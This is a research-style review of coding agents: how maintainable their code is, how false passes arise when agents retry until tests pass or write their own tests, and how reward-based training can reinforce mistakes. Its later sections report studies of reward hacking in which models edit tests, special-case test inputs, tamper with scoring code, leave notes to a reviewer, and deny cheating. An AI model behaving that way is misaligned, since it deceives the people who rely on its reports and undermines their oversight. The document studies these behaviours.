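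The benchmark offers no direct evidence on whether the structure of the agents' early code made their later work harder, because it grades only behaviour and speed, apart from a few checks on matters such as removing outdated functions. Across all models, 34.9% of attempts had passed every step so far in the first fifth of a task, but only 9.0% in the last fifth. Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Code that is hard to change could produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Most steps also retest earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired fault can cause repeated failures however tidy the code is, and some tasks are hard from beginning to end. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would complete only about 1% of eight-step tasks. Its actual rate is much higher, so its failures cluster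 in particular tasks.

### Separating bad code from hard tasks

To test whether agents' code makes the next change harder, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) held that change constant in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, emptied the functions relevant to each task, and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the project's existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task twice, once on the agent-written functions and once on the human ones.

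The four models did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 46.3% to 38.6% on the same benchmark. In the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one of the two versions, it was the human-written one 64% of the time. Each model had one attempt per version, and some of the comparisons were small.

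When a rewrite changed how a function checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high. Neither the complexity nor the length of the rewritten functions predicted which attempt would succeed. The two delivery functions handle errors differently. If someone asks for a country that isn't listed, the copied version returns no value, while the shared version stops with an error. Tests with the three listed countries wouldn't reveal this difference, but a later feature that relies on the error would fail with the copied version.

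Some later failures that look like poor maintainability therefore come from functions that already behaved differently but passed because the first tests didn't check for the difference. An AI judge attributed only about a fifth of the failures to such differences, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

### Projects that adopted AI tools

Benchmarks leave out the people who review and tidy an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity grows by 50% in projects that adopt a tool and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, the method attributes the extra growth to the tool. This is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike.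 The study matched projects on their earlier activity and found no significant difference in trends before adoption.

Projects that adopted Cursor added several times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. In a second analysis with stronger controls for size, Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings.

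The coefficient for complexity in the second analysis implies that when a project's complexity doubles, developers add about 39% fewer lines the next month, other things being equal. (The study gives 64.5%, apparently because of an error in converting from logarithms.) This is consistent with the idea that complex code slows people down, though adding fewer lines isn't necessarily bad.

In a 2026 follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the method to agents that submit whole pull requests. Most of the 518 projects adopted these agents in mid-2025. Complexity rose by 35% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools and by 43% in those that already used an AI editor. Only the first group sped up much, making 36% more commits (recorded changes). In some months before adoption, complexity and warnings already differed from those in the comparison projects,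 which weakens the case that agents caused the whole increase.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed these data and found that among projects new to AI tools, complexity rose by 53% in those that contained no written instructions for the agents and by 27% in those that did. Writing such instructions takes little effort, but teams that do so may be more careful in general. The estimates are also imprecise enough that chance could explain the gap.

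Other studies found no such harm. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment with 151 participants, mostly professionals, developers extended other people's code without AI help. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original author had used an AI assistant. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and found that projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes. However, projects mostly undo changes that cause visible trouble, so this is weak evidence about problems that take longer to appear.

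The analytics company GitClear has published widely cited figures on rising code duplication. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that GitClear compared code from before and after the launch of GitHub Copilot without identifying which projects used AI. Studies by He and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues found no significant average rise in duplication, so GitClear's figures are at most a reason to investigate further.

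### If agents do the maintaining

Hard-to-change code may not matter much if people no longer maintain it. An agent can make 30 identical edits without getting bored and search for copies that a person would forget. If the structure becomes hopeless, it can rewrite the program, as agents have already done with some very large ones. Programmers don't usually worry about the tidiness of compiled machine code, because they change the source code and compile again.

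Evidence supports part of this argument. Trivedi (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in complexity and code-checker warnings. Over 660 trials, Claude Code completed as many tasks on the messy versions as on the clean ones. On clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run, and reopened files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools and would presumably have benefited from a larger effect. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke well-structured code less often when reorganising it, but Claude Code showed no significant difference. The SlopCodeBench prompt that made GPT 5.5's code much tidier didn't improve its test results either.

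So untidiness alone seems to hinder a strong agent only slightly, at least over a single change. Patel and colleagues' results suggest that small differences in behavior are a more serious problem, since the agents in their study had trouble with code that behaved slightly differently from the original. Rewriting the program doesn't solve this. A compiler can regenerate machine code because the source specifies exactly what the program must do, but most software has no document that complete. Some requirements exist only in the old code, such as how it treats an unlisted country or a malformed file. An agent rewriting the program has to work out which of these details matter, and its choices will be checked by the same incomplete tests.

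Cheap maintenance by agents also helps only while the agents succeed. If an agent gets stuck, or if a person has to approve each change, as the maintainers in METR's study did, someone still has to understand the code. Costs also rose for the agents themselves in SlopCodeBench, where the average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start, though the programs had also grown and the later requirements may have been harder.

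A direct test would have agents make the same long series of changes under three conditions. In the first, they would keep extending their own code. In the second, they would start each step from a sound reference version, a comparison that Zeng and colleagues plan to add. In the third, they would rewrite the program at each step from the full list of requirements. If agents extending their own code passed as many hidden tests as those starting from the reference, at a similar cost, poor structure would matter little to them. If they fell behind but the agents that rewrote the program did not, rewriting would be a workable substitute for keeping code tidy.

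## Agents that retry until the tests pass or write the tests themselves

A coding agent that can run a test suite usually keeps editing the code or starting over until every test passes. If the task comes without tests, as new bugs and features usually do, the agent often writes its own. Both habits make a pass weaker evidence of good work than a pass from a single attempt at tests someone else wrote.

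### One hundred tasks, with and without retries

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks, 70 easy and 30 hard. Its attempts are correct 90% of the time on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. The test suite passes every correct attempt and one in five incorrect attempts (f = 0.2).

With one attempt per task, the agent gets 64.5 tasks right on average, 63 of them easy, and all of these pass the tests. It gets 35.5 wrong, and 7.1 of those also pass. So about 72 tasks pass, and 90% of those are right.

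If the agent tries again whenever the tests fail, every task eventually passes, because even a wrong attempt has a one-in-five chance of passing. Out of 100 attempts at a hard task, 5 are right and pass, but 19 of the 95 wrong ones pass too. The first solution to pass is therefore right only 5 times in 24, or 21% of the time. On an easy task, it is right 90 times in 92. Across all 100 tasks, about 75 of the final solutions are right.

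| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks that pass | Right | Wrong | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 65 | 7 | 90% |
| 3 | 87 | 72 | 15 | 83% |
| 5 | 92 | 73 | 19 | 79% |
| 10 | 98 | 74 | 24 | 76% |
| No limit | 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% |

Retrying raises the pass rate from 72% to 100% by adding about 10 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones that pass the tests. Anyone who sees only the pass rate will think the agent now solves every task correctly.

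The number of attempts before a pass helps in judging whether the work is right. In this example, 90% of first-attempt passes are right, but only 58% of second-attempt passes and 28% of third-attempt passes. By the third attempt the easy tasks are nearly all done, so almost every new pass comes from a hard task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, they found more wrong answers among the problems that had taken the model more attempts. An agent could easily report its number of attempts along with the test result.

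### A limit that more attempts cannot raise

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false passes put a ceiling on what retrying can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let q be the chance that a single attempt passes, whether it is right or wrong. Then, for one task and at most N attempts,

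chance of ending with a right solution = precision × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt has passed, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Precision here is the chance that a passing solution to this task is right, and it doesn't depend on N. For a hard task in the example, q is 0.24. The agent ends with a right solution 5% of the time with one attempt and 19.5% of the time with up to ten, and this rate can't exceed 20.8% however many attempts it makes. If the checker never accepted wrong work, precision would be 100%, and an agent with any chance of solving the task on each attempt would eventually solve it.

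Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger test suites to decide which solutions were correct. One exercise is to find the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

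Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests. Even with unlimited retries, several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. The share of passing solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models.

How long an agent should keep trying depends on how much harm a false pass does. If a false pass does c times as much harm as a right solution does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of its new passes are right. With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, so in the 100-task example the agent should make a second attempt, where 58% of new passes are right, but not a third, where 28% are. With c = 4 the threshold is 80%, and the agent should stop after one attempt. On HumanEval, the best number of attempts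 was often below 10 even when computing time was ignored, and with c = 4 it was 5 or fewer for all four models shown. When false passes were harmful enough, it was best not to use the weaker models at all.

Those models are old and the exercises are tiny, so the numbers won't carry over to current agents, but the ceiling applies to any checker that can accept wrong work. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o makes far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its passes are wrong, but its mistakes are harder to catch. A team that switches to a better model should therefore measure f again.

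### When attempts are not independent

The 100-task example assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, so each wrong attempt has a fresh 20% chance of passing. It also gives every task the same f, which strongly affects the result. Suppose instead that the suite catches every mistake on 80 of the tasks and none on the other 20, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks in both groups. The average f is still 0.2, and one attempt per task still gives 72 passes, 90% of them right. But retrying until every task passes now gives about 93 right solutions instead of 75, so retrying slightly improves precision, from 90% to about 93%. This is because only right solutions can pass on the 80 well-tested tasks, though the hard tasks among them take 20 attempts on average.

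Real test suites fall between these two cases. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of exercises with poor tests accounted for many of the wrong passes, and that the share of wrong passes still rose with more attempts. The split between easy and hard tasks is also realistic. Iyengar counted 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had solved, and 67 that fewer than 5% had solved, although faulty hidden tests probably account for some of these.

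Retrying also affects how strict a check should be. Iyengar looked at SWE-bench patches that a language model had scored for correctness. With only one patch per task, discarding low-scoring patches cut the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and there were no others to replace them. With several patches per task, a strict filter became worthwhile.

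After a failure, most coding agents read the error message and edit what they have, which can produce a proper repair or code that fits the test and little else. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured both outcomes. One system wrote a patch for each of 449 bug reports and another wrote a test, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the first try, 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For the other 220, the model could revise the code or the test up to 15 times. Another 22 patches then passed their generated test, but 14 of them were wrong. Of the eight that were right, one had been right before any revision. The revisions also broke two patches that had been right, so retrying solved a net five more tasks.

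One of the 14 concerned Django's administration pages, which showed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test tried a single value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. After revision, the central part of the patch was, in outline:

```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

This converts the value to JSON and passes the test. But if the conversion fails, the page shows the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test includes a value that can't be converted and expects the page to display it unchanged.

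### Code and tests from the same misreading

Suppose someone asks an agent to lock an account after three failed logins in a row. The agent overlooks "in a row" and writes this:

```python
def is_locked(logins):
    return logins.count("fail") >= 3

def test_three_failures():
    assert is_locked(["fail", "fail", "fail"]) == True

def test_success_in_between():
    assert is_locked(["fail", "ok", "fail", "fail"]) == True
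```

Both tests pass. A customer who mistypes a password once a month will be locked out in the third month, and the second test requires that lockout. If a colleague later corrects the function, that test will fail and the correction will look like the bug. As with the programmer who believes 1900 was a leap year, more tests based on the same misunderstanding would not reveal the error.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured how often an agent's fix and its test are both wrong. An agent using GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test for each of 433 bug reports. A test counted as right if it failed on the old code and passed with the human fix. About 38% of the fixes and 28% of the tests were wrong. If these errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 10.6% of tasks, but both were wrong on 19.9%. When the test was wrong, the fix was wrong 72% of the time.

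The study suggests that a shared misreading explains this. Difficulty could also explain part of it, since a confusing bug report makes both a wrong fix and a wrong test more likely, even if different people write them.

Nearly half of the wrong fixes (80 of 166) came with a test that counted as right but was too lax to catch the mistake. In one example, SymPy left out the brackets around a denominator when printing a formula, which changed its meaning. A lax test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text, so it would accept any other wrong text.

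### Test files that check little

Some tests that agents write have no real oracle, meaning a check that the code behaved correctly. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files from a collection of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They found that 80.2% of the changes had a weak oracle or no explicit one. A weak oracle might check only that a result exists or that the program called a certain function. A strong oracle compares a result with an expected value or checks for a particular error.

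The measure is syntactic, because a program searched the added lines for common assertion patterns. The program matched human labels on 86.7% of a sample, but it can't determine whether an assertion expects the right answer, so a test that checks for the wrong value can count as strong. It can also underrate tests, because when an agent adds a few lines to a file that already has good assertions, it searches only the new lines. New files avoid this problem, and the share of them with strong oracles ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the 80.2% figure mostly reflects Codex during that period.

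After adjusting for size, popularity, agent, type of task and language, Banik and colleagues found that pull requests whose tests combined several kinds of strong oracle had 1.28 times the odds of being merged compared with those whose tests had only weak oracles. That would raise a 70% chance of a merge to about 75%. Before adjustment, the strong-oracle group had the lower merge rate, 59.7% against 72.6%, but it also added about four times as much code and went to more popular projects, which makes a merge harder. The adjustment can't rule out that better-run projects both get better tests and merge more pull requests.

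Agents also write many temporary test files while they work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, so the agents were partly using them to see what the program did. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote them on 83.6%. When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files, the number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500.

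So writing more tests did little to help these models. *REAgent* (2026), however, reports that even imperfect generated tests can substantially improve an agent's repairs. Both results can be true, because a test can help an agent find a bug and still be poor evidence that the bug is gone.

### How well agents' tests judge other patches

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 real programming tasks and ran those tests on 82,579 patches from a range of models. Each task had about 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones, as judged by its official tests.

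| Model writing the tests | Tests fail on old code and pass with human fix | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a strict standard, since one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails a task. The researchers had also removed tasks that agents found easy to write tests for. The middle columns are more useful for deciding whether to trust a pass. With Claude Opus 5's tests, a correct patch was at least 4.7 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. If 60% of an agent's patches were correct, about 88% of those that passed would be correct.

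That is useful but probably too optimistic for an agent that checks its own work, because the patches came from many models and most did not share the test writer's reading of the task. The low acceptance rate for correct patches is also a problem for an agent that retries, because it may keep changing correct code until the code passes a mistaken test.

Some of the errors are disagreements about what the task required. In one task, the web server Caddy refused to start if a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an error message for an empty setting. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required the error message, and therefore rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

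*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance on a broader set of 222 tasks. Only 47 involve changing code, while the others involve work such as calling the right tool or handling a customer's request. An agent had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. Across 19 models, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

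In the records the researchers analysed, about nine in ten of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution. Such a checker catches every mistake, but it is useless because it also rejects all valid work. One checker for a banking task had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless query for looking up past disputes. It rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query.

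The agents had tested their checkers, but often with examples that could not expose the error. For a Django task, the agent's checker rejected changes to `__init__.py` files, although the task allowed them. The agent tested the checker on a valid patch to a different file, and the checker accepted it. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". As in the login example, the tests shared a mistaken assumption with the code they tested, but here that code was itself a checker.

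Official graders have such faults too. The researchers had to discard 35 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark because its grader counted skipped tests as passes.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents specifications, typically more than 5,000 words long, for 165 command-line programs and asked them to write a complete test suite for each program without seeing it. The researchers then ran the suites on versions of the programs with planted faults, about 74 per program, each breaking one requirement.

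The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that were nearly all correct (96% passed on the real program), but they caught only 55.5% of the planted faults. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%. When the same agents wrote the programs themselves from the same specifications, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests, so the agents had evidently understood most of the requirements but didn't test them all. In one program, a search command accepts several files, and the planted fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file. Another program produced a script for the wrong command shell, and Claude's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

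These faults are deliberately narrow, and a single reference test catches most of them, so 55.5% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary bugs that agents' tests would find. Across the three benchmarks, though, agents' tests tend to demand things nobody asked for when the request is vague, and to be valid but leave gaps when it is precise. Most users' requests are closer to the vague kind. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the programs, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

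### Writing the tests first

An agent that writes the tests before the code can't copy the expected answers from its own program. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* tried this in a system that also tightens each test by running it on deliberately flawed versions of the fix.

| Method | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Test first, then tightening | 69.4% |
| Tightening only | 62.4% |
| Test first only | 61.0% |
| Neither | 61.4% |

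Writing the test first made no difference by itself but added seven points when the system also tightened the test. This may be because a test written first is less likely to be fitted to a wrong fix but can still be too lax to reject one. Writing the test first also doesn't keep the agent from misreading the request, so the agent that overlooked "in a row" would have written the same two tests even if it had written them first.

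Even perfect tests help little if the agent can't use them well. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the benchmark's hidden tests, the number of tasks it solved rose only from 229 to 243 out of 449. Of the patches that passed those tests, 5.8% broke something else. A stronger model would probably gain more from having the tests.

### Using a different model for the tests

A second model that sees only the request might notice the words "in a row", but models tend to overlook the same things. Egashira and colleagues pooled the test suites of three models from three companies. The pooled tests caught 59% of the planted faults, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5's tests alone in this count. Two of the three models were considerably weaker than Claude, so a pool of equally strong models might do better. The detailed specifications also left little room for misreading, the kind of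 mistake a second model should help most to catch.

Having a separate program write the tests isn't enough if the same model runs both that program and the one writing the patches. Ahmed and colleagues used this setup in their experiment, and 22% of the patches that passed on the first try were wrong.

### Requiring new tests to fail on the old code

FrontierCode requires that an agent's tests fail on the old code. For bug fixes, this rule catches many of the tests that Banik and colleagues would class as having no oracle. The check takes one extra run and doesn't need a second model.

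However, a test can fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, yet still accept flawed fixes. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* took 1,104 generated tests that met both conditions and split them into a stricter and a laxer half by how many flawed fixes each accepted. It then gave each test to an agent trying to fix the same bug.

| Test given to the agent | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with it |
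|---|---|---|
| Stricter half | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Laxer half | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Tests that did not meet the criterion | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The whole benefit came from the stricter half. An agent at work also has no human fix to compare with, so it can confirm only that a test fails on the old code and passes on its own new code. Both login tests would meet that requirement. They fail on the old code because it never locked an account, and they pass on the new code because it contains the same mistake as the tests.

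## Training models on test results

When an agent retries until the tests pass, the underlying model doesn't change. Training on verifiable rewards does change the model, by reinforcing solutions that pass the tests. The model can therefore learn to repeat mistakes that the tests miss, even on tasks with different tests or none.

### One group of eight solutions

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls it "learning by trying". In a common version, one step goes like this:

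1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same task, say eight. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The trainer runs the tests on each solution. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward.
4. An update to the model makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

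Suppose three of the eight solutions are right and pass, two are wrong and pass, and three are wrong and fail. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625.

| Solutions | Reward | Push on each | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 right, pass | 1 | +0.375 | +1.125 |
| 2 wrong, pass | 1 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| 3 wrong, fail | 0 | −0.625 | −1.875 |

The update depends only on the reward, so it treats the two false passes exactly like the correct solutions, and two fifths of the upward push goes to wrong code. If all eight solutions pass, or all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

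### Random errors and repeated errors

Training can survive many wrong rewards if they fall at random. Let p again be the share of attempts that are right, s the chance that right work passes, and f the chance that wrong work passes. The average push is then

on right work: (1 − p)(s − f)

on wrong work: −p(s − f)

In the group of eight, three attempts are right (p = 3/8). All three pass the tests (s = 1), and so do two of the five wrong attempts (f = 2/5). Measured against the group's average score, right work gets +0.375 on average and wrong work gets −0.225. Whenever right work passes more often than wrong work (s > f), training favours right work overall, and a noisier checker only slows training down.

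This result assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of passing, but the same code normally gets the same outcome each time it is tested. If the two false passes share a mistake that the tests never catch, every round of training pushes the model towards that mistake. The table compares the two cases in a simplified model of training, where each round doubles the weight of solutions that pass relative to those that fail.

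| Rounds of training | Pass rate, same mistake always missed | Right solutions, same mistake always missed | Right solutions, false passes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 | 77% | 46% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 60% | 96% |

When the tests always miss the same mistake, precision stays at 60% throughout training, and the model ends up with the same share of right solutions that it would have reached without training if it could retry without limit. That share can be much lower on a hard task. If 1 attempt in 100 is right and 10 in 100 are wrong but pass, training moves the model towards passing every time while being right 9% of the time.

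Real training covers thousands of tasks, which helps. If a model fails to handle missing values, the tests for one task may miss the mistake but those for another will catch it, so the habit may lose more reward than it gains. Training is therefore likely to remove the kinds of mistake that test suites often catch, such as crashes, and to leave those they rarely catch. The SusVibes results fit this, since newer models wrote far more working code but the share of it that was secure hardly rose. However, the newer models differed from the older ones in much more than their training on tests.

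The simplified model also assumes that training only changes how often existing kinds of solution appear. *What Broke & Why* reports something close to this from its fairly small training runs. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of tasks the trained model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Larger runs may teach a model more new kinds of solution.

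### Qualities that the tests never score

In the same group, one correct solution might copy the delivery calculation for every country while another uses a shared calculation. Both pass, so both get +0.375, and the reward gives the model no reason to prefer either. The same goes for a missing security check, a verbose comment or a duplicated helper function if the tests don't detect it.

Training a model only on whether its code passes tests doesn't necessarily make the code worse. The model keeps the habits it learned from human code, which may be good. But those habits can get worse if a bad one happens to correlate with passing. For example, putting extra checks around every line might prevent a few crashes, and training would then reward the clutter along with the robustness.

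Reward hacking is more serious because the reward itself reinforces the bad behaviour. The model gets a high score without doing what the checker was meant to measure.

### When cheating is the only way to pass

Suppose a training task asks for a leap-year function, but one of its tests wrongly expects 2024 not to be a leap year. No correct function can pass. This one can:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
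    if year == 2024:        # only here to satisfy the test
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

If seven of eight solutions are honest and one special-cases the tests, the average reward is 0.125. Subtracting that average gives each honest solution −0.125 and the special-cased one +0.875, more than twice what a correct solution got in the earlier group. If all eight are honest, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing, so a broken task trains the model only when a solution cheats.

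AI companies train on such tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and fixed those environments before using them again. Human reviewers had dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

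Two months before, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other tasks whose instructions did mention a reviewer.

### What METR saw in 2025

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, describes models that changed the scoring code or found the stored answer instead of solving METR's programming and AI research tasks. For instance, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 for a faster program, the model interfered with the timing and returned a result the scorer had already calculated.

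The rate of hacking depended heavily on the tasks. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task it hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, although those tasks were also harder and used different software around the model. METR probably missed some hacks, because each of its two detection methods missed some that the other caught.

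The model did not simply misunderstand the tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried this. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real-world research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. People could also earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

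A model gets no reward in such an evaluation, so METR infers that the model learned the behaviour in training. That is plausible, since the tasks resemble those used in training, but METR did not train any models to check.

### ImpossibleBench

Deciding whether a solution is a hack often takes an expert. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that nobody can pass honestly. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and had a model alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" task changes a single expected answer so that it contradicts the description. A "conflicting" task keeps the original check and adds one that requires a different answer.

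The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some of the one-off passes may be honest mistakes, because a vague bug report can make an altered test look like a legitimate requirement. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.1 defended the behaviour the altered test required as backward compatibility. This explanation is much less plausible for the conflicting tasks. On one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which fit in a single file and have a precise description, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

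The agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the test inputs, or made their results compare as equal to any value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. The models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so cheating was not just a last resort.

Changes to the instructions made a large difference in some settings:

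| Change, on conflicting tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | over 85% | 1% |
| The same | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
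| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The stopping option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. These results seem inconsistent with METR's, where instructions hardly changed o3's behavior. One likely reason is that the successful instructions gave the model something else to do. An agent told only not to cheat still has an unsolved task, but it can finish its work if it is allowed to hand the task to a person.

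Few tasks are impossible on purpose, so a cheating rate of 54% doesn't mean that half of GPT-5's ordinary work was dishonest. But the audits of SWE-bench Pro showed that faulty tests are not rare. When another model reviewed the agents' work, it caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench.

### Rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, includes similar tests with impossible tasks. The summary *Reward Hacking* lists these rates:

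| Impossible tasks | Model | No instruction about hacking | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less and responded better to the instruction not to cheat, but even with that instruction it still cheated on a fifth of the impossible programming tasks. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

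Later results vary widely between companies. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. If each model had 125 runs, 0.8% is a single run, so the order of the leading models means little, but the gap between them and the worst models is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also defines hacking broadly, counting, for example, an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team needed.

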